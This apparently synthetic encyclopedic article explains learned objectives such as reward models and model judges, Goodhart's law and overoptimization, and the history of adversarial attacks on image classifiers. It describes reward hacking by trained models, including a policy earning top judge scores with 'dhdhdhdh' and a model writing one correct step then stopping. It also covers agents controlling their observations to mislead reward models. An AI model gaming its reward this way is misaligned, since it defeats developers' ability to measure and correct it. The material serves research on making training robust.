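# Optimizing against a learned objective finds its adversarial inputs

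## Learned objectives, adversarial inputs and optimization: the background

In machine learning, a learned objective is a scoring function that engineers fit to data and then use as a target for another system. The best-known kind is the reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Developers train chatbots to produce answers that this network scores highly. The score stands in for the intended objective, which is what the designers want it to measure. Some AI safety researchers argue that every learned objective gives high scores to some bad inputs, and that a system optimized hard enough against it will drift toward those inputs.

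### Why designers learn an objective

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error against a numerical reward. Its early successes came in domains where a programmer could write the reward down, such as games with a score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives scrambling an egg as an example of a task whose reward nobody knows how to write. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula will often produce behavior that maximizes the formula without doing what people wanted. Demonstrations don't always help either, since a person may recognize a good movement by a robot with a very non-human body but be unable to demonstrate it.

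A person could instead score every attempt, but these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. So Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of clips one or two seconds long, fitted a reward function to the comparisons, and trained the agent to maximize it. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The drawback is that the reward for the other 99% is a prediction that no human checked.

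The same problem occurs with text. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, wanted good summaries of Reddit posts. The standard automatic metric, ROUGE, measures word overlap with a reference summary, which is a rough proxy for quality. By human judgment, optimizing their learned reward model gave better summaries than optimizing ROUGE. Quality eventually fell when either the reward model or the hand-written metric was optimized too far, but it peaked sooner and at a lower level with ROUGE.

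Designers can do without a learned objective where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, calls rewards from such a checker hard to hack as long as the checker is trustworthy. However, these rewards don't show which steps of the reasoning helped. Most writing and advice has no such checker.

### What each kind of objective takes in and puts out

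A classifier takes an input such as an image and returns a label from a fixed list, usually with a confidence for each label. It becomes an objective when someone searches for inputs that raise one of those confidences.

A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from a language model with an added output layer that produces the number, and trained it on pairs of summaries in which a person had marked the better one. For each pair the training procedure lowers this loss:

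−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, which is the predicted probability that the person picks the preferred response. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response leads by 2 points, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. Minimizing the loss therefore raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's. The effect is strong for pairs in the wrong order and very weak for pairs with a wide correct margin. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, and Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

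The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged, and a single score has no absolute meaning. The loss also covers only the pairs in the dataset, so it doesn't directly constrain the score of a response unlike any of them. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^470 sequences of 100 tokens, while Stiennon and colleagues had about 65,000 comparisons. As training changes the system's outputs, the reward model has to extrapolate further from its data.

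A process reward model scores each step of a piece of reasoning, while an outcome reward model scores only the whole solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues trained a process reward model at OpenAI on 800,000 human labels. It outputs the probability that each step is correct, and the solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82; if one of them drops to 0.1, the product falls to 0.08. Some newer process reward models output text instead. Those in *ScalePRM* (2025) mark each step "correct" or "incorrect" and finish with a yes or no. All of these models are learned functions, and *VeriGate* lists bias, miscalibration and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend) among their weaknesses.

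A value model takes a state, such as a half-written response, and predicts how much reward will follow. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually use this prediction as a baseline, making an action more likely if it led to more reward than predicted. In planning, a program can instead optimize the prediction directly by searching for the action with the highest predicted value.

A model judge is a language model prompted to grade a response, given the original prompt and grading instructions. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes ordinary model judging, where the criteria are mostly implicit, from grading against a rubric, which is an explicit list of criteria. *Autorubric* (2026) shows that rubric grading can now be cheap. Its training set-up used 402 prompts with about seven yes-or-no criteria each, and the reward was the score from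 Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Grading for fifty training steps cost about $12, and the average score on validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795.

Such gains need careful interpretation. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a similar experiment on medical questions in which one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, graded responses both during training and in the final evaluation. The final evaluation used criteria written by experts, but a quirk of the grader could still raise both the training and evaluation scores.

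### Adversarial inputs in the narrow and the wide sense

The term "adversarial example" became familiar through image classifiers, in a narrow sense. Someone changes a correctly classified image slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier gets it wrong. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines this small-perturbation adversarial example as an image within a small distance ε of a correctly classified one, with the same true label but a different output from the classifier.

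In the wide sense, an adversarial input need not start from an existing image. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. They describe a range of constraints on the attacker, from allowing only undetectable changes to no constraint at all. Song and colleagues give the example of an attacker who puts stickers on an existing stop sign, or manufactures a new one in a different font and size that people still recognize as a stop sign but the classifier does not.

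A defense against small perturbations may not protect against other adversarial inputs. Song and colleagues attacked a classifier of handwritten digits with a mathematical guarantee that small perturbations of a set size could fool it on at most 5.8% of images. They generated new digits from scratch to fool it, and human raters confirmed that 88.8% of these were real digits that the classifier had misread. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives a simpler example, in which a defense against small changes to every pixel does not protect against a small rotation.

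For learned objectives in general, an adversarial input is one, found by search, that the learned objective scores high but the intended objective would score low. It need not resemble a good input or look innocent. This broad definition is the relevant one in training because the system being trained is a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability, and nothing in the score itself keeps a policy close to a correct answer.

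Stiennon and colleagues wrote a few candidate adversarial inputs by hand. They used a post's title as a (poor) summary and compared it with the same title repeated twice. Their larger reward model scored the single title higher only 58.4% of the time, against 84.6% for the smaller one. They also added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice. Here the smaller model did worse, scoring the original summary higher only 34.3% of the time, against 74.5% for the larger. Both models also tended to score longer summaries higher, but this is a systematic bias that appears on ordinary outputs without any search.

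### Three ways to optimize against a score

The most direct way is to follow the gradient with respect to the input. A neural network is differentiable, so anyone with access to its weights can compute how the score would change if each number in the input went up a little, and then shift the input accordingly:

x ← x + ε · sign(∇r(x))

The fast gradient sign method changes an input with a single gradient step. Projected gradient descent repeats that step while keeping the result within a set distance of the original. These methods suit images because pixel values vary almost continuously. They are harder to apply to text because words are discrete, so attackers need a workaround.

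Best-of-n draws n outputs from a fixed policy and keeps the one with the highest score. It changes no weights and can only return outputs that the policy could already produce. Lightman and colleagues used it to test their reward models on competition mathematics, with up to 1,860 solutions per problem. Selecting with their process reward model gave correct answers to 78.2% of problems, and its lead over the outcome reward model widened as n grew. Heavy selection against a learned score can keep improving results, at least on problems like these.

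Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of those that scored higher than expected. Each round samples from a policy that earlier rounds have changed, so an output that was once extremely rare can become common. But the policy must first produce that high-scoring output, or an intermediate one whose reinforcement makes it more likely. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point.

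With any of these methods, the intended objective may improve at first and then get worse while the learned score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) call optimization past that point "overoptimization" in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

### How far a policy has moved, and a worked example

Researchers usually measure the movement of a policy by its KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence from a reference policy, commonly the one it started as. For a new policy q and a reference policy p it is

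KL(q‖p) = E[log(q(y)/p(y))], with y drawn from q.

The KL divergence of a new policy from the original is the average, over outputs drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the new policy makes each output. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Identical policies have a divergence of 0, and a policy that makes everything it produces ten times likelier than the original did has a divergence of 2.3 nats.

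The usual formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n and the original policy is log n − (n−1)/n, which gives about 1.8 nats for n = 16. Stiennon and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both used it as the exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. For example, if a policy outputs heads or tails with equal probability and heads scores higher, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is a close approximation when every output is improbable and n is not too large, as is usual with long text.

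Suppose 1 output in 100,000 is bad but scores above all the others. Best-of-n returns a bad output whenever its n samples include at least one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^n.

| n | Chance of picking a bad output | KL divergence (formula) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0 nats |
| 16 | 0.016% | 1.8 nats |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 5.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 8.2 nats |
| 100,000 | 63% | 10.5 nats |

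At n = 16, a tester who reads a few hundred outputs will almost certainly see nothing wrong, but a service that answers a million requests this way would give about 160 bad answers. Strong selection is dangerous only if the bad outputs score above everything else, as they do here. If they sat only at the 99th percentile of scores, best-of-100 would pick one about 0.04% of the time and best-of-1,000 practically never, because good outputs with higher scores would be chosen instead.

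Reinforcement learning can concentrate probability far more sharply than best-of-n. A policy that gives a bad output half the time, and otherwise behaves as before, is only about 5.1 nats from the initial policy. Best-of-n with the same divergence (n of about 430) picks a bad output 0.4% of the time. A modest divergence therefore doesn't rule out such a policy, though training might not find it. Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods of optimization. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, but in principle a small, well-aimed change could alter behavior a great deal.

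### Goodhart's law

The general idea behind all this is older than machine learning. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four forms:

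- Regressional: the measure is the goal plus noise, so selecting for high values also selects for noise.
- Extremal: optimization moves into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: someone raises the measure by a route that does not affect the goal, like a teacher who changes the grades.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals games the measure, like the people said to have bred cobras for a bounty.

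*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional form with a team that drafts basketball players on height alone. On average, the players will be worse than their height suggested, but still better than players picked at random. Gao and colleagues work this out exactly when goal and noise are independent and normally distributed. If the two have equal variances, half of any gain in the measure is a gain in the goal, and optimizing the measure harder never makes the goal worse.

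With their own reward models, the true score instead rose and then fell. They attributed the fall mainly to the extremal form, meaning that the policy's outputs had left the range the reward model was trained on. Noise can also do harm if large errors are common enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top values.

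"Adversarial" has two senses here. Gao and colleagues reserve the adversarial form of Goodhart's law for a policy that actively manipulates its reward model, which they thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do. But a policy can find an adversarial input without trying to manipulate anything. For example, if doubled titles happened to score well, a policy that drifted into repeating the title of every post would have found one through the extremal form of the law.

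## The argument and its development since 2016

The case for expecting trouble from learned objectives has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A learned objective differs from the intended objective on some outputs.
2. Some of these differences are large and upward, so that certain bad outputs score above the good ones.
3. Optimization makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whatever the cause of the high score.
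4. Therefore, enough optimization ends in the errors.

### What each step needs

Some difference between the two objectives is almost inevitable in practice, though not logically necessary. Developers have finite data, and raters make mistakes that a reward model can learn. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) note that with unlimited data from the right distribution, a large enough network could learn the correct reward function, in the extreme case as a lookup table. They also show that a suitable reward function exists whenever good behavior is possible. It rewards the agent if and only if the agent's full history of actions and observations belongs to the set of acceptable histories. The first premise is therefore a claim about how much data developers can collect and how well their models generalize from it.

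The errors also have to be large overestimates. If the reward model underrates a good output, the designers lose that output, but the error doesn't lead the policy to a bad one. As the best-of-n example showed, even an overestimate does little harm if good outputs still score higher. Ordinary accuracy tests are little help in detecting large, rare overestimates, because a rare error barely changes an average. Overrating one output in a million by 20 points adds only 0.00002 points to a reward model's average error.

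Leike and colleagues mention one way very large errors could arise. Many networks use piecewise-linear activation functions, which make the output linear far from the training data, so the estimated reward goes to plus or minus infinity as inputs become more extreme. This requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values have a maximum and text comes from a fixed vocabulary, so for images and text the large errors would have to come from odd combinations of ordinary values.

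The third premise is nearly true by construction. A score is one number, with no record of where it came from. If an excellent answer and a nonsense string both score 9, a training step that uses only the score reinforces them equally. Designers can add another term, such as a KL penalty, that distinguishes the two if the original policy was much less likely to produce the nonsense.

The word "enough" in the conclusion assumes that the optimizer can reach the errors. Suppose the initial policy has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing a particular bad output, and training draws ten million samples. If the policy never changed, the chance of seeing that output would be 1 in 100,000. Training will find it only if more common outputs lead toward it, each scoring a little higher than the last. The designers may also stop training before it gets that far.

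Two points remain disputed. The first is whether every learned objective has bad inputs that score above the good ones (existence). The second is whether a particular optimizer will find such inputs before training stops (reachability). Someone can accept existence and still not worry much, just as the owner of a safe knows that some combination opens it but doesn't expect a thief to find it.

### The 2016 statement and its remedies

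*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) states the argument in a few lines. The paper describes five research problems about accidents in machine learning, including reward hacking, and illustrates them with a fictional office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for seeing no messes, it might close its eyes.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) traces reward hacking to six sources, including learned rewards. A sophisticated reward function will have to refer to abstract concepts, such as whether the agent has met a conceptual goal. Neural networks may have to learn those concepts, and they can be vulnerable to adversarial counterexamples. More broadly, a learned reward over a high-dimensional space may be open to hacking if it has "pathologically high values along at least one dimension."

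A rough calculation shows why the number of dimensions matters. If each of 10,000 independent directions had a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing such a peak, the chance that none did would be about 1 in 22,000. Directions in a real network aren't independent, so the true figure could be very different. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues said only that learned rewards may be vulnerable, not that all of them are or that an agent will find the weakness.

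They were more definite about how lopsided the contest is. The system in training may be a powerful agent, while the reward function is a static object that can't respond to attempts to game it. Their first proposal was therefore to make the reward function an agent too. They offered ten remedies in all, which they called preliminary. Five of them bear most directly on errors in a learned reward:

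| Remedy | How it would work | Limit they acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reward functions | A reward agent looks for situations that the system claims are high-reward but a person labels low | The reward agent must be more powerful than the system it checks |
| Counterexample resistance | Adversarial training, changes in architecture, uncertainty about the network's weights | Adversarial counterexamples are only one form of reward hacking |
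| Multiple rewards | Combine several rewards by average, minimum or quantile | Some bad behavior may affect all of them together |
| Reward capping | Limit the maximum reward | The robot can still close its eyes |
| Reward pretraining | Train a fixed reward function before the agent starts | The function can't learn any more, which may create other weaknesses |

The other five deal mainly with bugs and with agents that interfere with their own reward. Designers could base an agent's reward on the future it plans, so that planning to overwrite the reward function lowers its reward. They could hide from the agent how its reward is produced, verify and isolate the code, or make the agent indifferent to certain variables. They could also plant weaknesses as trip wires and stop any agent that exploits one, though a capable agent might recognize the trip wire and avoid it.

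Two of the remedies, capping the reward and using several reward models, have limits. Suppose good answers score up to 10 and a nonsense string scores 50. Capping the reward at 10 removes the string's advantage but leaves it tied with the best answers, so training doesn't favor either. With several reward models, the benefit depends on whether their errors are independent. If each of three models overrates one bad output in 1,000 and their errors are independent, all three overrate only one bad output in a billion. If they learned the same mistakes from the same data, the figure stays near one in 1,000.

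Reward pretraining fits poorly with the rest. It protects the reward function from an agent that could influence it, but it also produces the kind of static target that Amodei and colleagues worried about.

The same paper also recommended learned rewards for cases where thorough evaluation is impractical to repeat often. It suggested training a model to predict the reward and giving less weight to uncertain predictions. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote it, also co-wrote the 2017 paper that learned rewards from human comparisons. They evidently saw the weakness as a problem to work on rather than a reason to avoid the method.

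### Whether the agent can produce the input

Leike and colleagues proposed reward modeling in 2018 as a general way to build agents that do what their users intend. They distinguish reward gaming, in which an agent exploits an error in the reward function, from reward tampering, in which it interferes with the code, hardware or feedback. Adversarial inputs are one possible source of reward gaming.

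Leike and colleagues' main addition to the argument is that an agent usually can't give its reward model any input it likes. Someone attacking an image classifier can set every pixel, but an agent has to act so that its environment produces the right observations. If a cleaning robot's reward model overrated a strange pattern of light and shadow, the robot would have to arrange the office to create that pattern in front of its camera. Leike and colleagues thought an agent might manage this in a complex enough environment.

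For a chatbot this constraint almost disappears. The reward model scores the chatbot's output directly, so the policy can produce any possible string in a single response, and the only limit on finding an adversarial input is how likely the policy is to generate it. The constraint partly returns when a language model works as an agent and its score depends on files, test results or replies from other people.

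Christiano argued that the same constraint could make the problem more dangerous, because an agent needs a great deal of control over what it observes, and therefore over its surroundings, to reach the strangest inputs. These inputs may be no worse than random on average, but the ones the agent can bring about will tend to be those where it has gained influence. He thought it might be enough for people to label the problematic observations and retrain the reward model on them. The danger arises if the reward model is very hard to fix. Designers might then make it harder for the agent to control its observations, until only an agent able to overpower the designers could still do so.

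Leike and colleagues argued that a better reward model can solve reward gaming in principle, but they considered it a major open question whether developers could build a good enough one in practice. They thought this might be the weakest point of their approach. As reasons for hope, they cited successful training against learned rewards in grid worlds, Atari games and simulated motor control. These settings are fairly closed, so the successes are limited evidence about systems that can write any text.

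They also explain why a reward model can't simply give a low score to anything unfamiliar. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that no human would have recommended, and it turned the game in the program's favor. A useful reward model has to give a high score to a good but unexpected solution like this one and a low score to a loophole, although both lie outside its training data.

Three of the approaches that Leike and colleagues discuss bear closely on this problem. Users can give feedback during training, so that the reward model is updated as the agent changes and people can correct the loopholes the agent finds. Developers can train other agents to search for weaknesses and add what they find to the data, although this might require too many labels to be practical. Developers can also estimate the reward model's uncertainty, but the deep learning methods of 2018 did not do this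 well enough for unfamiliar inputs. Leike and colleagues also suggest that a more capable agent that has already learned concepts such as cooperation and fairness might need much less feedback to learn what people want.

### Worst-case performance

Christiano treated the problem as one of worst-case performance. If a powerful system could quickly do irreversible damage, good average results are not enough, and it must never fail too badly, even on rare or novel inputs. In 2018 he considered this difficulty one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI systems built with known methods might be impossible.

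His basic proposal was to search for the failures first. *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) describes a red team, an adversary working for the designers, that repeatedly looks for inputs that lead to catastrophe so the system can learn from them. He did not think this could work on its own, but hoped to combine it with other techniques.

A search for failures can always miss some. Christiano gave the example of a system whose Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. A tester would find the tenth failure in about 17 minutes, the twentieth in 12 days and the thirtieth in 34 years. The world is far more complex than any training procedure, so a deployed system could run into failures the tester never found.

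He suggested giving the tester tools to interpret the network or to alter some of its internal computation. Formal verification could in principle prove that no bad input exists, but it needs a specification of "bad," and designers use learned objectives because they lack one.

Christiano distinguished benign failures, in which a system meets something unfamiliar and performs badly, from malign ones, in which it remains competent but works toward an unintended goal. He thought eliminating every benign failure was neither necessary nor possible. But searching against a learned objective can turn an ordinary prediction error into a malign failure. Suppose a system predicts people's preferences and then searches all available strategies for the one with the highest predicted approval. If the prediction is even slightly wrong, the system uses its full ability to exploit the mistake.

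Christiano also set a standard that allows adversarial inputs to exist if they are hard enough to find. A system should behave acceptably, with high probability, on any distribution of inputs that is easy enough to sample from. Testing a system against this standard means measuring how hard its failures are to find, which depends on who is searching. A more capable optimizer may find failures that testers miss. He hoped to keep the overseers ahead by giving them AI assistance.

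The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that he founded, still works on this problem. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC describes a plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Because the model is trained against the estimate, the plan calls for an adversarially robust estimator. The plan depends on several components that ARC has not yet shown will work.

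*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR.AI, applies the argument beyond reward models, to alignment proposals that rely on vulnerable learned systems. The researcher Alex Turner has objected that an agent does not have to search for whatever its own values would score highest.

### Reports from people who train models

By 2025 practitioners were describing adversarial inputs as a routine obstacle. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that reinforcement learning against a model judge is "almost guaranteed" to find adversarial examples. He thought such training might work for 10 or 20 steps but not for 100 or 1,000.

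His example came from training a model on mathematics problems, with a language model grading the solutions. Training went well until the reward suddenly jumped to nearly perfect. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh." The grading model's own training data had contained no such string, and it was giving these solutions full marks.

Karpathy named neither the models nor the set-up, and his step counts are rough. Even so, this case meets every condition in the argument: the output was worthless, the judge gave it the maximum score, and ordinary training produced it without an outside attacker. The obvious repair is to add the string to the judge's training data with a score of zero, but Karpathy said the new judge would still have infinitely many adversarial examples. He thought they would probably become harder to find after a few rounds of repair, though he wasn't sure.

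*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives a less bizarre example. Training against a supervised process reward model led to reward hacking in every language model tested, even when the researchers combined its scores with rewards from a checker. Replacing it with an unsupervised process reward model made the hacking milder in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. That language model learned to write one correct reasoning step and stop, which earned a high reward without solving the problem. Because the step was correct, this looks more like a gap in what the reward measured than a wild scoring error like the one "dhdhdhdh" produced. Adding the checker's rewards did not delay the hacking or necessarily improve final performance.

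The Chinese company DeepSeek is more optimistic. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for tasks a program can't easily check, the company replaced reward models that output a single number with a generative reward model, which uses a rubric to reason about a response. The policy itself does this grading, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answers. DeepSeek calls the resulting scoring "highly robust."

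A grader that improves during training addresses the 2016 complaint about a static reward function. But it is still a learned objective, and a network that grades its own work may have the same blind spots in both roles. A successful training run is good evidence that developers can use such a grader in practice, but much weaker evidence that no adversarial inputs remain.

Several of the 2016 remedies are now standard tools. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) lists ensembles of reward models, a form of multiple rewards, and adversarial retraining, a form of counterexample resistance. It also lists three defenses that were not among the ten proposals: larger reward models, corrections for known biases such as length, and KL penalties. According to the paper, existing defenses typically either require developers to know the misleading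 features in advance or repair the reward model once, without monitoring what later optimization exploits. Karpathy objected to patching the judge for much the same reason.

The adversarial inputs a policy can reach may also change as models become more capable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that training on apparently harmless shortcuts can teach a model to represent the evaluator as separate from the task, a strategy that transfers to other tasks. A policy with that strategy could find adversarial inputs by reasoning about what the evaluator is likely to reward, without having to stumble on them through small improvements in its score.

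### From 2016 to current practice

After the 2017 work on robots and games, the next steps in Christiano's publication list are *Fine-tuning language models from human preferences* (2019), which used a KL penalty, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and *Recursively summarizing books with human feedback* (2021). Developers later added feedback from AI models. According to a review by Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), rewards from automatic checkers became the basis of a major new training stage in 2025. In 2026 DeepSeek adopted its generative reward model for tasks that such checkers can't easily cover.

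## Attacks on image classifiers and the dispute over their cause

Researchers have attacked image classifiers longer and more thoroughly than any other learned functions, and anyone can check the result of an attack by looking at the image.

### Small changes to correctly classified images

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image's pixels that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel within its normal range. They found such a change for every image they tried, in every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals.

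Random noise caused far fewer errors. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to some handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, but the classifier got about half of them right. It got none of the adversarial versions right, although their changes were much fainter.

The adversarial images also worked on networks other than the one they were made for. Images made to cause errors in one small network caused them in an even smaller one 20.3% of the time, while somewhat stronger random noise caused none. Some of these images also caused errors in networks trained on entirely different examples, so overfitting to a particular training set could not be the whole explanation.

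Szegedy and colleagues thought of adversarial examples as rare pockets in the space of images, which random sampling would seldom hit. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler cause. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction that its weight favors, the score changes by

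ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute weight. Each change can be tiny, but their effects all add up.

Suppose the image has 32 × 32 color pixels, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and the average absolute weight is 0.05. The absolute weights then sum to 153.6. Changing every number by 8/255, or about 3% of its range, in whichever direction lowers the score reduces it by 4.8. A score of +3 for the correct one of two classes (a probability of 95%) would fall to −1.8 (14%). Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only about 0.09 if the weights are all equally large. A 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many inputs, so if the average absolute weight stayed the same, an attacker could get the same shift by changing each input one forty-ninth as much.

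Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers make deep networks nearly linear because such networks are easier to train. They tested this with the fast gradient sign method, which treats the network as linear around the image. On handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On this account, attacks transfer because networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both got an adversarial image wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

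*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against the literal version of this account. Many networks are made of linear pieces, and the path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many of these pieces, when it should have stayed within one if the network were linear there. The attack's direction also crossed more pieces than random directions did. The score could still climb fairly steadily from piece to piece, so small effects may add up even though the network isn't linear.

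### Images optimized from scratch

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, dropped the requirement to start from a real image. They used an evolutionary algorithm that made random changes to a population of images and kept the image for each class that had received the highest confidence from the classifier so far, with no other criterion. They had hoped the results would be recognizable.

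Instead they got static and abstract patterns. For handwritten digits, every run took fewer than 50 generations to produce unrecognizable images that the classifier labeled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations its median confidence was 21.59%, though for 45 classes it labeled images with over 99% confidence. When the algorithm evolved regular patterns instead of separate pixels, the median reached 88.11% in 5,000 generations.

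The patterns shared features with the classes the network assigned them. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Removing some of a pattern's repeated elements often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the network had learned the features that distinguish a class from others, rather than the overall appearance of its members.

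Of the early attacks, the evolutionary one is most like training a policy to maximize a reward. Evolution favors whatever raises the score, as reinforcement learning does, and it does not have to stay near a correct answer. Neither method needs the scoring network's gradients. The main difference is that a chatbot's training starts from a model that already writes sensible text, and a KL penalty can keep it close to that model.

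These classifiers also had no "none of the above" option, which makes their high confidence on nonsense less surprising. Goodfellow and colleagues found that one digit classifier was more than 50% confident in some digit on 98.35% of random noise images. But a reward model trained only on plausible answers has a similar gap.

One classifier in their tests, a radial basis function network, made no such errors on noise. It is confident only near particular points in the space of images, so it generalizes poorly.

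Nguyen and colleagues also tried to fix the networks by adding the fooling images to the training data under a new label and retraining. With handwritten digits, fifteen rounds of this made no difference, and evolution kept finding new images that scored 99.99%. With AlexNet, a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. They suspected that the patterns were easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. Averaging the scores of three different networks helped less, and evolution still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

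### Adversarial training and the defenses that failed

The most successful defense against small changes is adversarial training. At each step an attack alters the training images to raise the network's error as far as it can within a set limit. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered images, which keep their original labels. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the objective as

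min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with no entry of δ larger than ε

Here θ stands for the network's weights, δ for the change to the image x, y for the correct label and L for the loss. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is the training.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a one-step attack in training, which cut the network's error rate on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence on the examples it still misclassified was 81.4%. Later versions of this training use stronger, multi-step attacks. With ten steps, a common choice, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation.

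Many other defenses appeared to work until someone designed an attack specifically for them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from one conference in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Seven worked at least partly by making the gradient useless to an attacker, which hides adversarial inputs without removing them. The researchers broke six of those seven completely and the other partly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen more, even though the inventors of those defenses had tried to test them against tailored attacks.

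The public ranking RobustBench runs the same set of strong attacks on every entry and invites outsiders to submit better ones. Its maintainers write that, after more than 3,000 papers, it is still unclear which approaches really work.

### How robust the best classifiers are

RobustBench's most popular test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small color images in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each color value by up to 8/255. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the most robust classifier in the ranking gets 75.28% of the attacked images right. Without an attack, it gets 93.6% right, and the best ordinary classifier gets 99.50%.

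Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues set that record in 2024 with *MeanSparse*, by modifying an adversarially trained classifier that had scored 73.71%. After training, they replaced internal feature values close to the feature's average with the average itself, so that an attacker could no longer exploit small variations there. The same method reached 62.12% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a perturbation limit of 4/255.

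Bartoldson and colleagues had built the 73.71% classifier using 500 million training images, most of them synthetic. They predicted from many smaller runs that more data and computing power would slowly raise robust accuracy to a plateau near 90%. Reaching that plateau with 2024 methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors then available.

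The team also estimated human accuracy on the same images. Three members labeled the 2,629 attacked images that their classifier had got wrong. Average human accuracy was 90.46%, assuming that people would get all the others right. The team judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the original object. Without those images, accuracy rises to 96.46% for people and 79.49% for the classifier.

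This comparison favors the people, because the attack targeted the classifier and nobody searched for images that would fool the three raters. Still, after more than a decade of work, the classifier fails on about a quarter of attacked images, and the benchmark covers only tiny changes to the images. This is some evidence that adversarial inputs are hard to remove.

### Bugs or features

The linear account explains how small changes can add up, but not why networks respond to patterns that people can't see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that those patterns help predict the label.

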